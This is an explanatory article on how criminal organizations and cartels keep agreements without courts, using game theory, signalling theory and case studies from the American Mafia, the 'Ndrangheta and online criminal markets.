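# How criminal organizations and cartels enforce agreements without courts

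## Why agreements outside the law are hard to keep

Criminal organizations and cartels depend on agreements that no court will uphold. A drug wholesaler who delivers on credit cannot sue for payment, and a firm that has agreed with its competitors to keep prices high cannot sue a competitor that undercuts it. Many such agreements fail, but some last for decades, and economists, sociologists and historians have studied how the parties keep them. Much of this work uses the term extralegal governance for rules, dispute settlement and punishment that come from a body other than the state.

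In October 1725, a lawyer for the English highwayman John Everet filed a claim that Everet's partner in robbery, Williams, would not account for the takings. According to the magazine Mental Floss, the lawyer, Jonathan Collins, probably hoped the filing alone would frighten Williams into settling. Williams did not settle, and a month later the judges heard the case, fined Everet's solicitors for contempt and made Collins pay the costs. Both partners were later hanged.

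The partnership made sense for both men as long as each could expect his share. But whichever man held the goods after a robbery would gain more by keeping them than by sharing them, and the other knew it. That gave the other man a reason to hide some of the goods himself, or not to ride out with such a partner at all. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all parties but each expects the others to break it once they would gain by doing so.

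English courts later made their refusal a general rule. In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), Lord Mansfield held that no court will help a man whose claim rests on an illegal or immoral act. A later judge, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, said that gains and losses from illegal dealings usually stay where they have fallen. The refusal therefore favours whoever is holding the money when the deal breaks down, and a careful criminal will want to avoid paying or delivering first.

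### Why the court is missing

Deals lack the backing of a court for different reasons, which affect how hard they are to keep. When the deal is itself a crime, as with drug sales and, in many countries, price fixing between firms, the parties have to hide it from the state whose courts they would need. The members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, can announce their oil quotas to the press because they are sovereign states and break no law that binds them when they agree to limit output. But no court has the power to make a government pump less. Prisoners live under closer state supervision than almost anyone, yet a prisoner whose customer has not paid for smuggled tobacco cannot ask a guard for help without admitting his own offence, although the customer cannot move away to avoid paying.

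*The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas, 2001) lists prohibition as one of several reasons the state may not enforce agreements. Others are geographic, social or ethnic distance from the state, and the state's collapse. In those places, there may be no court to enforce even a lawful sale of cattle.

Economists use "cartel" to mean a group of independent sellers who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually by fixing prices or output. A drug "cartel" is usually a trafficking group that buys, moves and sells drugs and fights its rivals. Such a group may contain alliances that are hard to keep together, but calling it a cartel does not mean its members have agreed on a price for cocaine.

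### When a deal enforces itself

Some deals hold without a court because each party would lose more than it would gain by breaking them. Economists call these self-enforcing agreements.

Suppose two drug sellers agree to keep their prices up, and each makes a profit of 50 a month (the figures are invented) while both keep to the agreement. A seller who secretly undercuts the other takes most of the customers and makes 80 that month. The other then finds out and stops cooperating for good, so from the next month on they compete and make 30 each. Cheating therefore brings the seller an extra 30 in the first month and costs 20 in every later month.

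Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the later months count. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's gains count today, given impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A profit of 50 next month is worth 50δ today, the month after 50δ², and so on, and the whole stream adds up to 50/(1 − δ). A cheater gets 80 at once and then the stream of 30s, which starts a month later and is worth 30δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it when

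50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 50 ≥ 80 − 50δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6 both courses are worth 125. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (cheating profit − cooperative profit) / (cheating profit − punishment profit).

The discount factor δ depends on the interest rate and the chance that the relationship ends. If money earns interest of 5% a month, next month's 50 is worth 50/1.05 today. If there is also a chance q that arrest, death or the loss of the business ends the relationship before then, the seller has to multiply that value by (1 − q). So δ = (1 − q)/1.05. This reaches 0.6 only if 1 − q is at least 0.63, so the deal survives if the chance of an ending each month is below about 37%.

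Interest does very little of the work in this example. With no risk of an ending, 5% a month (a steep rate by the standards of a bank) still leaves δ at about 0.95, far above what the deal needs. The danger comes from the chance that there will be no next month. Changing the profits also moves the threshold a good deal:

| Cheating profit | Cooperative profit | Punishment profit | Lowest δ at which the deal holds | Highest chance of an ending, at 5% interest |
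|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 110 | 50 | 30 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 80 | 50 | 45 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 80 | 50 | 0 | 0.375 | 61% |

In the third row, competition is nearly as profitable as cooperation, so a cheater has little to fear from it. In the last row, the punishment takes away the cheater's whole income, and the agreement can hold even if the partners' dealings are more likely than not to end each month. Violence can push the punishment profit down to zero or well below, which is one reason it is useful to criminals who want their partners to keep promises.

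The condition must hold for each party separately, so one member who expects to be in prison soon can break an agreement that suits everyone else. The parties must also discover cheating quickly, which price-fixing firms often cannot count on doing. Finally, the agreement must have no known end date. If two sellers know that December is their final month, each will cheat then because the other cannot retaliate afterward. Cooperating in November therefore earns nothing in December, so each cheats in November too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

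Meeting the condition also does not mean that the parties will cooperate. If each seller expects the other to undercut him from the start, it makes sense for him to undercut too, and both can keep doing so indefinitely, even with a discount factor of 0.95. To cooperate, they still have to reach an agreement and trust each other to keep it.

The threat must also be believable. In the example it is, because going back to competing is the seller's most profitable choice once trust has gone. A threat of violence can be harder to believe, because a man who has promised to shoot a cheat may later decide he would rather not run the risk.

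### Enforcement by an outsider

A court, by contrast, can make a debtor pay a creditor he will never meet again, even if neither of them cares about the future. This is third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the deal punishes whoever breaks it. It lets strangers make one-time deals for large sums, which self-enforcement handles worst.

Legal trades also differ in how much they depend on enforceable contracts. Wholesale diamond dealers rely on verbal agreements that often involve hundreds of thousands of dollars, as the economist Peter Reuter noted in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), while car retailers commit to nothing without a signed contract. Losing access to the courts would presumably hurt car retailers much more than diamond dealers.

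Some criminals pay a mafia to enforce their deals. But mafias cannot turn to outsiders to settle their own disputes or enforce their own agreements, and so, according to Catino in *Mafia Organizations*, they write rules for themselves and punish those who break them, with violence if necessary. Nobody can force a mafia to honor its deals with clients either. It could take a fee and then side with the richer party, so its protection depends on a self-enforcing agreement, which it keeps only because it wants future fees or fears its clients.

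### Crime that is organized and organized crime

Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, thought that ordinary language muddled the question of whether criminals solve these problems by building large, disciplined firms. He told Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, that a gang of car thieves may be organized, but nobody calls it "organized crime". Schelling (1976), in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?*, reserved that term for a monopoly maintained through extortion.

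On this view the bookmaker and the drug dealer are mostly victims. They are easy to extort because they cannot go to the police, and whoever extorts all of them in a city has something close to a monopoly. Schelling noticed that small laundries and restaurants had been extorted too, although their trade was legal. They dealt mostly in cash and kept poor accounts, so their owners could hide the payments. An owner who knew that his competitors were also paying had less reason to complain, because he lost no ground to them.

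A monopoly may be able to enforce discipline that separate criminals cannot. In *Crime and Economics*, Schelling gave the example of a hijacker who is tempted to kill a truck driver because the driver could testify. The killing helps that hijacker, but the public anger and extra policing fall on the whole underworld. All hijackers might be better off if none of them killed drivers, yet each has a reason to make an exception for himself. This is the commitment problem again, with many parties instead of two. A monopoly or a trade association would suffer all of the backlash and could punish the killer. Schelling called the argument important but not decisive, and he did not think it applied to every criminal trade.

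### Why most criminal enterprises stay small

Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein studied three illegal trades in New York in the mid-1970s: bookmaking, loansharking and numbers (an illegal lottery). In *Disorganized Crime*, Reuter drew on police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and criminal informants. He found many small enterprises, a lot of them marginal and short-lived, and new sellers could enter large parts of all three markets without facing threats. Official bodies, by contrast, had long held that the Mafia controlled such markets through violence and by bribing police. One group of sports bookmakers did try to fix prices, but it failed badly because it could neither identify nor coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

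His explanation in the National Institute of Justice essay starts with how illegality affects a business. Its contracts are unenforceable, the police may seize its assets at any time, and everyone in it risks arrest. Police also let minor figures off in return for information about major ones, so each person hired adds to the boss's risk. The boss therefore splits up the work and lets few people know who he is, but he loses the savings that a large legal firm would make. He also cannot easily borrow to expand, because he has no audited books to show a lender. Econlib, an online economics reference, describes the same pressure as an informational diseconomy of scale, meaning that keeping track of people becomes disproportionately costly as the firm grows.

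Fear is an imperfect remedy because a boss who punishes on suspicion will sometimes punish the wrong man, and honest employees will want higher pay for running that risk. Reuter mentions Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso whose office investigators bugged in the 1960s. De Carlo strongly suspected that the manager of one of his numbers banks was cheating him and tried repeatedly to confirm it, but he never disciplined the man.

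Police make self-enforcing criminal deals harder to keep, even when they catch nobody in the particular deal. Arrests and seizures shorten the time the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, which lowers the discount factor. Leniency for informers raises the profit from cheating.

Reuter acknowledges that New York was a hard place to monopolize anything, with five Mafia families and a separate district attorney in each borough. His case that other cities resemble it rests more on economic reasoning than on counts of firms. That reasoning shows that illegality makes enterprises smaller than they would otherwise be, but not that they must all be small. He also accepts that some illegal markets were under central control, such as bookmaking in Miami, where control rested on corruption and a monopoly of the wire service that carried racing information. He thought such control was usually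 possible because a single police authority could sell protection, and by 1985 American enforcement had become too fragmented for that. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, kept to much the same position, that there is less to organized crime than there appears to be, though in some times and places these groups do control markets and people's lives.

Mafias seem to be an exception because they last. The Sicilian Cosa Nostra dates to the mid-nineteenth century and the American one to the early twentieth, and Catino counts mafias among the most resilient organizations, longer-lived than many legal firms. But Catino is mostly describing organizations that govern and sell protection, while Reuter is mostly describing enterprises that sell a product. A bookmaking business may close within a year while the mafia family that takes a cut from it carries on for generations. Selection also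 skews the comparison somewhat, since criminal groups that broke up after a few years did not become famous as mafias. Few mafia bosses die of old age, so a member weighing a promise against a quick gain may expect a much shorter future for himself than for the family.

### The jobs that an agreement must get done

Without a court, the parties or someone they trust must do the following work themselves:

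- choose partners, although a cheat or an informer will try hard to look like a good one;
- bind those partners, so that walking away or talking to the police costs them something;
- set rules, because people cannot punish cheating until they agree on what counts as cheating;
- detect cheating, often while hiding their own conduct from the state;
- punish it, at a cost that the punishers are willing to bear;
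- settle disputes, including honest ones in which both sides believe that the other broke the deal;
- survive the loss of leaders, whose personal word may have been all that held the arrangement together.

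## Choosing partners when anyone may be lying

A burglar who needs a driver cannot advertise for one, because the police may hear of it. Even if he finds someone willing, a person who will break the law for money is also more likely than most to cheat a partner for it. Thieves often steal from each other, according to *A matter of mistrust*, an article in the magazine of the RCMP, the Canadian police force, and news of a man's reputation spreads poorly and is often wrong. Some criminals get around this by dealing with people they already know. *Trusting the Untrustworthy* (Greene, 2024), a review of research on illegal markets, cites evidence that drug dealers are more likely to defraud strangers than long-term customers. But a criminal who deals only with old friends will sometimes be unable to find the partner he needs.

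In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta asked how criminals tell a stranger they can work with from a dangerous one. How a stranger talks doesn't help them decide, because some people in the underworld are informers and some outsiders learn the slang. A professional thief makes this point in a passage from the book, reprinted in Jason Kottke's blog post *Criminal ISO other criminals*.

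### When a signal is worth believing

Gambetta's answer comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence used to explain how an employer can judge job applicants whose productivity is invisible, as Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021) recounts. A costly signal is an act that shows a trait because those who lack the trait would find it too expensive. It separates the two kinds of applicant perfectly when

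- the genuine applicant gains more from being accepted than the signal costs him, and
- the impostor gains less from being accepted than the signal costs him.

Suppose joining a crew is worth 10 to a real burglar and 6 to an informer whom the police pay (again, the figures are invented). If a test imposes a burden of 8 on either man, the burglar will take it and the informer won't. At a burden of 4 both men will take it, and at 12 neither will. Now suppose the police want this crew badly and will pay the informer 50. No test that burdens both men equally can work any more, because any burden heavy enough to deter the informer would also deter the burglar. The crew needs a test whose burden is light for a burglar and very heavy for an informer.

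Honest people can fail such tests too. Gambetta also studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have to decide quickly whether the person hailing them is a passenger or a robber. He told Social Science Bites that in New York even Black drivers would not pick up young Black people, who found it too difficult and complicated to prove that they were real passengers.

### Prison, tattoos and incompetence

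Time served in prison gives a crew fairly good evidence that a recruit is a real criminal. Other people can confirm it, and many criminal organizations require it of new members, according to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010), a political scientist's review of the book. A burglar who has already served two years can simply mention them, while an undercover officer would have to spend real time in a cell or persuade convicts to lie for him. The test is much weaker against a real convict who has agreed to inform in return for a shorter sentence. It also doesn't show whether a recruit will share the takings.

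Tattoos can reassure criminals that a partner won't leave or change sides. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2009) quotes Gambetta's argument that criminals cover themselves in tattoos because it ruins their chances of going straight, so that defection becomes "not so much unprofitable as impossible". Farrell's example is a prisoner at Pollsmoor in South Africa with "Spit on my grave" tattooed across his forehead. The prison's gang hierarchy, the Number, requires such marks as well as a spoken oath. Reason's *Reading People's Faces*, another review, makes the same point about a man with Aryan Brotherhood tattoos on his face, who could hardly start a new life in witness protection.

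This works only as long as the mark puts off honest employers and neighbours. Reason notes that tattoos on the neck and wrists have become ordinary, so criminals now have to use the face and eyelids. Members of the yakuza, the Japanese mafia, favoured tattoos covering the whole upper body, and one study estimated that between 40% and 70% of them had cut off all or part of a little finger. They also used to carry business cards giving their gang and rank. Members find each other much more easily where the authorities tolerate a gang that openly.

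Gambetta argues that incompetence can make a criminal easier to trust. A man who is visibly bad at honest work depends on his boss for his income, so the boss has less reason to fear that he will leave. Farrell mentions that Gambetta applies a similar idea to Italian academia. But a capable man can do a job badly on purpose, so incompetence should persuade a boss only if he has watched the man fail for years, or if the failures have cost the man real money. An incompetent employee is also less useful to a boss who needs skilled work done, such as cracking a safe.

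### Vouching, and how Joseph Pistone got past it

An applicant who can prove little about himself can have a member vouch for him. That member has to answer for what the applicant does, so if the applicant lies, the group can punish someone it already knows and can reach. In the American Cosa Nostra, a member does not tell a stranger that he belongs. A third man who knows that both are members introduces them and calls the newcomer "a friend of ours". "A friend of mine" means only an associate, whom the speaker knows but no family has inducted. To pass as a member, an impostor needs a real member to risk his own life by lying for him.

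The members of the New York Mafia who vouched for Joseph Pistone did not know that he was an FBI agent posing as a jewel thief named Donnie Brasco. He had been infiltrating the Mafia since September 1976, according to the American Mafia History Website. Anthony Mirra introduced him to the Bonanno crime family. Benjamin "Lefty Guns" Ruggiero, an ordinary member, then mentored him, as Crime Library's *The Bonanno Family* describes, and Ruggiero's superior, Dominick "Sonny Black" Napolitano, wanted to induct him. By midsummer 1981, Pistone was close to becoming a member.

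Three men had now accepted Pistone, but the second and third could rely on earlier judgments, so the three approvals together may have been little better evidence than Mirra's alone. The penalty for vouching badly may even have protected Pistone, because a man who vouches for someone and later doubts him puts himself in danger by saying so.

Pistone also put in the time the family required. A private swindler would not spend almost five years earning trust for one theft, but the FBI could pay an agent's salary for that long, and it wanted to catch the whole family. All That's Interesting's *The True Story Behind ‘Donnie Brasco’* credits the operation with putting 100 mobsters in prison. Having to commit a serious crime would have been a much harder test for an agent than waiting, and the crime would also have given his partners evidence against him.

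The men who had trusted Pistone suffered for it. Days after he began to testify, the authorities recovered Napolitano's body from a creek on Staten Island, with both hands cut off, according to The Mob Museum's *Joe Pistone*. Federal agents arrested Ruggiero before the Mafia could reach him. He served ten years and died of cancer two years after his release. Pistone went into hiding with a $500,000 contract on his life and retired unharmed in 1986.

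It is less certain than most accounts suggest that these were punishments for vouching. *Massino Flipped Scripts for Sonny Black,Tony Mirra Mob Murders* (Cosa Nostra News, 2011) reported testimony that year from the former Bonanno boss Joseph Massino, by then a government witness. He said that neither Napolitano nor Mirra was killed over the Pistone affair, the reason writers had long given. If he was right, the best-known murders attributed to a bad recommendation had another motive. Sources also disagree about why the Bonanno family lost its seat on the Commission, the council of Mafia bosses. Salvatore Gravano, a Gambino underboss who turned informant, attributed it to embarrassment over Pistone, according to The Mob Museum. Crime Library dates the loss earlier and blames the family's drug dealing and disorder.

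### What a test costs in good recruits

Even an imperfect test can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose 100 people want to join a gang, and 5 of them are informers. A test passes 90% of the genuine applicants and 20% of the informers. On average it lets in 85.5 of the 95 genuine applicants and 1 of the 5 informers, so the share of informers falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

The gang then picks a crew of ten. If each man independently has a chance s of being an informer, the chance that the crew includes at least one is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰. This is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, without the test and about 11% with it.

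| Screening | Genuine applicants accepted | Informers accepted | Chance that a crew of ten contains an informer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 40% |
| The test | 85.5 | 1 | 11% |
| Two such tests, if their errors are unrelated | 77 | 0.2 | 3% |
| A test that half the informers pass | 85.5 | 2.5 | 25% |

The test turns away 9.5 good recruits, more than two for every informer it keeps out. A second test turns away about 8.5 more, and it will probably keep out fewer informers than the table suggests, because an informer whose handlers prepared him for one test is more likely to pass the other. If the police learn what the gang looks for and 50% of their informers get through instead of 20%, the test loses about half of its benefit.

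A gang can also reduce this risk by using fewer people. An untested crew of three has about a 14% chance of containing an informer, not much higher than for a tested crew of ten. That fits Reuter's finding that illegal enterprises in New York tended to be small.

Whether the test is worth the loss of good recruits depends on how much damage an informer does. If admitting an informer harms the gang fifty times as much as losing a good recruit, the test is worth using whenever more than about one applicant in 400 is an informer, and easily worth using when 5% are.

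But that 5% will change. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) treats the number of impostors and the effort spent on catching them as depending on each other. In its model, how much the targets care about catching impostors determines how common impostors are, and moderately accurate checks can keep them rare even when the stakes are very high. A long spell without informers is therefore poor evidence that the gang can drop the test, because the test may be the reason the police stopped trying to plant them.

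### Recruitment to London gangs

Street gangs have an advantage over the burglar looking for a driver, because they can often watch a recruit grow up. In *Street Gang Recruitment* (2012), the criminologist James Densley asked why gangs take only some young people from similar backgrounds. He found that London gangs prize an established reputation for effective but "disciplined violence", according to a summary of his research on the sociology site The Society Pages. An outsider would find it hard to invent a history of fights that the neighbourhood remembers. Discipline matters too, because a recruit who attacks people at random brings police attention to everyone around him.

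Much of what is known about these gangs comes from their members. *'We'll show you gang'* (Densley and Stevens, 2014), a related article, draws on interviews with 69 self-described members and associates of London gangs. These people know things that police files leave out, but they have a reason to make their gang sound more selective than it was. A young man who joined because his cousin was already a member, for example, may prefer to say that he earned his place.

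### Signals that scholars find afterwards

The same doubt applies to much of Gambetta's evidence. His examples range from ancient Rome to modern Japanese gangs, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, and an author with that much to choose from will find cases that fit. A prisoner may get a tattoo because he is bored or because his friends have one. The theory can also explain opposite facts. If skill makes a recruit useful and incompetence makes him loyal, a boss could welcome either, so the theory predicts little until it specifies which he will want for which job.

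Gambetta made one testable prediction, that prisoners who arrive without a record of violence will fight more because they still have to show that they are tough. Young prisoners and women should therefore fight more than their conduct outside would suggest. Duck of Minerva reports that the evidence supports this, with violence falling as prisoners get older and women in prison at least as violent as men. The age pattern is weak support, since young men also fight more outside prison. The result for women is stronger support, though it could partly reflect guards recording women's fights more strictly.

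In *Selection into Street Gangs*, Pyrooz and Densley (2016) tested the theory on a national survey that followed young Americans over time. They built a scale of hard-to-fake signals to see whether it helped explain who joins a gang. The abstract calls the analysis "suggestive", which seems fair, because a survey of this kind can show that the young people who joined had sent the signals beforehand, but not that the gang chose them for those signals.

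### Ratings and deposits in online markets

Online criminal markets provide better evidence, because buyers and sellers leave a written record of what they ask for before they deal. They also know less about each other than a burglar knows about someone he meets in a bar. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) describes sellers who hide behind nicknames and doctor their screenshots. Some malware contains a back door for attacking the buyer, and a seller who promises one customer exclusive use of stolen card numbers can sell them to several others.

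Many of these markets let customers rate sellers. On exploit.in, a Russian-language forum, a user's score is the sum of the positive and negative votes from other users. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examined the forum's trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus programs. Sellers with high scores could charge more, and buyers cited a lack of reputation when they refused to deal. One asked why anybody would buy from a seller with no reputation or deposit. A deposit is money that a seller leaves with the forum and can lose if he cheats, so an honest seller gives up little more than the use of the money.

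New sellers have to attract clients with discounts and free work. One offered a discount to his first 50 clients, and another gave away three jobs, but only to users with a score of at least 15, presumably because a good review from an unknown account is worth little. Some sellers promised to redo the work free if antivirus programs detected it within several days. Such offers make sense for a seller who expects to stay in business, but also for a patient swindler if the final theft is large enough to cover the discounts.

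*Order without Law* (2017) also linked buyers' ratings to sellers' success, in this case on an online drug market. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) notes that past research consistently associates high scores with more sales, higher prices and longer careers. It adds that some studies distinguish costly signals, such as verified seniority and the use of escrow (a third party holds the payment until delivery), from a seller's praise of his own goods. Good sellers would probably attract both high ratings and repeat customers anyway, so these correlations may overstate the effect of the ratings themselves.

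Some closed forums also vet newcomers by charging an entry fee or asking existing members to recommend them. Recommendations bring back the weakness that Pistone exploited, and ratings do not remove it, because an undercover officer who delivers what he promised will collect good reviews like anyone else.

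## Binding partners through family and shared guilt

Screening shows a gang what a recruit is like when he joins. A real burglar with a good record may still rob his partners ten years later, or talk to the police once he faces a long sentence. To guard against this, partners can ask for a hostage, meaning anyone or anything he values that they can harm if he defects.

Some traffickers have exchanged hostages. Giacomo Lauro, a state witness, told Italian investigators in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers sent members of their "family" to Europe to guarantee the suppliers' promises with their lives. Their buyers in the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, sent hostages to Colombia in return (quoted in Gambetta and Przepiorka 2019, *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*). According to the RCMP article, mafiosi tend not to hold captives where the police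 are effective. They only need to know where a partner's relatives live.

### When a hostage holds a partner

Schelling and, later, the economist Oliver Williamson treated hostages as a way to make a promise believable. A partner keeps the deal if what he would lose by breaking it, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is greater than what he would gain.

Suppose a courier could steal a load worth 50 to him. Harm to his brother would be as bad for him as losing 400, and he thinks there is a 25% chance that the gang would find and hurt his brother if he stole the load. His expected loss from stealing is 100, so he delivers the load. If the police move the brother to a secret address and the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is only 40, so he runs off with the load.

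This assumes that the brother is safe as long as the courier behaves. If the gang might hurt the brother anyway, only the extra danger counts. Write L for the loss, G for the gain from defecting, p for the chance of harm if he defects and q for the chance of harm if he doesn't. He keeps the deal when

L × (p − q) > G.

With q at 15%, running adds only 400 × 0.10, or 40, to the courier's loss, so he runs even though nobody has protected his brother. A gang that hurts relatives at random therefore gains little loyalty by threatening them.

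Killing a mafioso's relatives can leave him with less reason to stay silent, and the Sicilian Tommaso Buscetta may be an example. During the Mafia war of the early 1980s, killers murdered eight of his relatives, including two sons and a brother, although none of them had a role in the Mafia. Buscetta then became a state witness, and killers murdered more of his family.

### Blood families and marriages in the 'Ndrangheta

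The basic unit of the 'Ndrangheta is the 'ndrina, a patriarchal blood family. Members' sons count as young men of honour from birth, and a ritual "baptism" formalises their membership years later. Sicily's Cosa Nostra, by contrast, limits the number of relatives in each of its "families" so that a few brothers cannot form a separate centre of power (Catino, Aziani and Rocchi, 2026, *Marrying for power*). The 'Ndrangheta also has a governing body above its clans, but the clans have long used marriage to bind themselves directly to each other.

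A marriage gives each clan relatives inside the other, and the children belong to both. This resembles the exchange of hostages between Calabria and Colombia, except that the spouses stay after the deal ends. The families arrange the marriage, and the bride may have little say. In 2014 one couple forced their thirteen-year-old daughter into an engagement with a boss's nephew to get access to his relatives' drug business.

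Catino and colleagues mapped these alliances using family trees from court files, along with documents from 40 anti-mafia investigations picked at random from 192. The largest connected part of the network had 623 families and 906 marriages. Seventeen clans that an investigative television programme had named as powerful had married into about three times as many other families as the rest had. *The network of interfamily marriages in 'Ndrangheta* (Catino, Rocchi and Vittucci Marzetti, 2022) had already found several centres in the network, each built around well-connected, powerful families.

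The 2026 study then deleted alliances in a simulation to see which ones held the network together. Deleting half of the alliances between ordinary clans reduced the share of families connected through chains of marriages by 40%, while deleting half of those involving a powerful clan reduced it by only 15%. There are far more ordinary alliances, so deleting half of them removes more ties, but the first 100 deletions also did about twice as much damage when they were between ordinary clans. Powerful clans have many overlapping ties, so losing one does little harm, while a marriage between two minor families may be the only link between distant parts of the network.

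These results come from court records, which cover some clans much better than others, and the map shows marriages from several decades as if they all existed at once. It also shows only who married whom, not whether the marriages keep the peace. Testing that would require comparing how often allied and unallied clans cheat or fight each other.

### How often members collaborate

A man who testifies against an 'ndrina usually testifies against his father, brothers or cousins, so one would expect few to do it. Catino and colleagues report that the 'Ndrangheta has fewer collaborators (members who testify for the state in return for protection or a lighter sentence) than any other Italian mafia. The Italian anti-usury site messinaantiusura.it (2021) reproduced figures for 2018 from a press report. They roughly support this claim for the three largest mafias, but the much smaller Sacra Corona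 Unita of Puglia had fewer collaborators than the 'Ndrangheta.

A count of collaborators is hard to interpret without some idea of each mafia's size. The number of members Italy holds under its harshest prison regime is a rough guide, and messinaantiusura.it (2023) gives this number for October 2022.

| Mafia | Collaborators under protection, 2018 | Prisoners under the harsh regime, 2022 | Collaborators per prisoner |
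|---|---|---|---|
| Camorra (Naples) | over 500 | 242 | about 2.1 |
| Cosa Nostra (Sicily) | 258 | 232 | 1.1 |
| 'Ndrangheta (Calabria) | just under 200 | 195 | about 1.0 |
| Sacra Corona Unita (Puglia) | 167 | 20 | 8.4 |

On this measure the 'Ndrangheta does much better than the Camorra but hardly better than Cosa Nostra, which avoids relying on relatives. The comparison may be unfair to the 'Ndrangheta, because prosecutors use collaborators to convict bosses. A mafia whose members stay silent will have fewer bosses in prison, which makes its ratio look worse than it should.

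Family ties should silence members but not the people they rob or extort. The figures for protected witnesses, who are victims rather than members, are consistent with this: in the second half of 2021 there were 23 in 'Ndrangheta cases, 11 in Camorra cases and 8 in Cosa Nostra cases (messinaantiusura.it, 2022). The numbers are small, but they suggest that fear of the 'Ndrangheta is not the only reason its members say so little.

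### Relatives who testified

Some members have testified despite pressure from their families. Emanuele Mancuso, who came from one of the most powerful 'Ndrangheta families, was one of them. To stop him from cooperating, his mother and the mother of his newborn child used the baby to put pressure on him, and an aunt told him how ill his mother was.

The Italian state tries to weaken this kind of hold by protecting relatives too. At the end of 2024 it was protecting 707 collaborators and 2,134 of their relatives, according to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). But protection works only for relatives who agree to leave, and it cannot stop a family from rejecting a collaborator. Mancuso's relatives were pressing him to stay.

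Protection also fails if the collaborator gives it up. Lea Garofalo first entered Italy's protection programme in 2002 and left it voluntarily in April 2009, Blitz Quotidiano reported. She was murdered that November. Italian courts convicted her former partner, Carlo Cosco, after their daughter testified against him.

The largest recent test of 'Ndrangheta silence is Rinascita-Scott, a set of trials of clans from the province of Vibo Valentia. In the main appeal, the court in Catanzaro convicted 154 of 216 defendants and acquitted 50, according to Secondo Piano News' *Appello Rinascita Scott, 154 condanne e assoluzioni*. The court also upheld a 30-year sentence for Luigi Mancuso, from the same clan as Emanuele.

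A separate, fast-track branch of the case took longer to settle. Italy's highest court partly annulled the earlier appeal verdict in May 2025, and the Catanzaro court set new sentences of up to 20 years on 21 May 2026 (Corriere della Calabria, *Rinascita-Scott, l'appello bis dopo gli annullamenti*, 2026). The dispute was largely about an aggravating factor, the reinvestment of criminal profits. A lawyers' strike has since delayed the final hearing for 28 defendants until 19 March 2027 (Il Vibonese, *Rinascita Scott, lo sciopero dei penalisti*, 2026).

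Much of the evidence in that branch came from inside one group in the city of Vibo Valentia. Bartolomeo Arena, one of its four leaders, described how it had broken away from the older local organization. Two other collaborators, Andrea Mantella and Camillò, also gave evidence. Corriere della Calabria's *Rinascita Scott, dalla "scissione" alla nuova condanna* (2026) reports Arena's account of two fellow leaders, the cousins Domenico Macrì and Francesco Antonio Pardea. Arena said Macrì had always resented being called Macrì and not Pardea, and could not bear that his cousin was more respected. The court sentenced Macrì to 15 years and two months and Pardea to 14 years and eight months.

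These trials show that blood ties can fail to keep members silent, but not how often they do. Prosecutors bring large cases when somebody has talked, so clans in which everyone stays silent are less likely to appear in court.

### Heirs and feuds

Recruiting sons solves much of the screening problem, because a father has watched the recruit since birth, but it leaves him few people to choose from. If ability is spread at random, the best of three sons will on average be more able than 75% of men, and the best of thirty applicants more able than about 97%. A son also counts as a young man of honour from birth, so turning him away for being stupid or reckless is awkward.

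Catino and colleagues find it puzzling that the 'Ndrangheta has prospered despite this. This may be partly because a clan can use skilled outsiders without admitting them to the family. At the first Rinascita-Scott trial, the court convicted Giancarlo Pittelli, a criminal lawyer and former member of parliament, of complicity from outside the organization and of disclosing official secrets. In December 2025, the appeal court reduced his sentence from 11 years to seven years and eight months, according to CityNow's *Sentenza Rinascita, pena ridotta in appello per Pittelli* (2025). Such outsiders have no blood ties to the clan, so it needs another hold on them.

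Kinship also makes quarrels hard to end. In San Luca, a small town in the Calabrian mountains, a Carnival prank in 1991 led to a fight and then to killings between the Nirta-Strangio and Pelle-Vottari clans. On Christmas Day 2006, gunmen killed Maria Strangio, the wife of a Nirta boss. On 15 August 2007, gunmen shot and killed six men outside an Italian restaurant in Duisburg, Germany, in an attack on the Pelle-Vottari side. An Italian court later sentenced Giovanni Strangio to life in prison for his part in the Duisburg attack.

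Business partners who fall out can stop dealing with each other, but a Strangio can't leave his family, and each murder gives more brothers and cousins a reason for revenge. Threats against relatives also stop restraining people. If the other clan will shoot a man's wife whatever he does, holding back barely reduces her risk of being killed.

### Evidence of a crime as a hostage

Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling proposed that the victim confess to a crime or, if he had none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could send the other to prison.

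Incriminating information has practical advantages over a relative as a hostage. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that it is easy to store and that the man it incriminates suffers himself if it gets out. The state also carries out the punishment, so the partners need no gunmen. But the threat works only if the police will act on a tip and are unlikely to discover the crime by themselves. In the terms used above, good detective work raises q. A burglar who expects to be caught anyway has less to fear from a partner who might report him.

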